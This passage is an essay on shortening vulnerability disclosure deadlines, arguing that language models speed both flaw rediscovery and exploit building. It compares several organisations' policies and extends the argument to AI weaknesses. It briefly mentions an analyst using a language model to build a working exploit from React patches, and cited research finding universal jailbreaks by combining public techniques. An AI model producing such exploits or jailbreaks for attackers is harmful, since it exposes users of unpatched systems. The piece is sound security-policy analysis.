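Software researchers themselves began to abandon the 90-day delay in 2026. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes the argument of Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. The delay assumed that few people would find the same flaw and that attackers would need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack. Anand argues that language models have made both assumptions false, and gives these examples:

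- He reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop buy goods for nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.
- After the developers of React, a popular web framework, released security patches, he used a language model to build a working attack from them in 30 minutes.
- A researcher agreed on a five-day delay with Linux distributors for a flaw called Dirty Frag. Within hours, somebody who had found the same class of flaw independently published it, before any distributor had a patch ready.

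Three striking cases don't show how often this happens, and a shop that gives away its goods is an unusually tempting target. Project Zero, which has broader experience, reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It no longer gives users an extra 30 days to install a patch, because attackers can already learn from the patch where the flaw is.

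Anthropic announced shorter deadlines three days later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the company thinks a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. The table compares these policies with Transluce's and with OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which favours software makers.

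| Organisation | What it reports | Usual limit before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Flaws its team finds | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| Anthropic | Software flaws its models find | From January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| OpenAI | Flaws it finds in other organisations' software | None by default |
| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities in public AI systems | 60 days |

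Vendors told Project Zero that shortening its deadlines immediately would expose unfixed flaws, or push them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones. Project Zero responded by phasing in the shorter deadlines. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects the people who maintain software to "burn out and give up". If he is right, the deadlines will cause more flaws to be published without getting more of them fixed.

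The argument about rediscovery also applies to models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite work that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques, so attackers could presumably find some of them too. If attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding a weakness on their own, their chance of finding it within three months is about 6%. If the monthly chance is 30%, the three-month chance is about 66%.

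The argument about patches applies less well to machine-learning models. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, without publishing code that attackers could compare with the old version. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, people can keep using the vulnerable version indefinitely. A car's camera may never receive an update.

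Shorter deadlines also work only if makers can fix flaws faster. AI tools can help a programmer write a missing length check, but they have not produced a complete fix for prompt injection. Anthropic promises to agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update and for flaws that require a change to a technical specification. Weaknesses built into cameras or the way language models read text are more like these exceptions than ordinary bugs.

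Faster rediscovery also makes it harder to keep an unfixable weakness secret. If attackers have a 30% chance of finding it each month, they are more likely than not to find it within two months. That may be long enough to restrict what an email assistant can send, but not to design and install a new camera.
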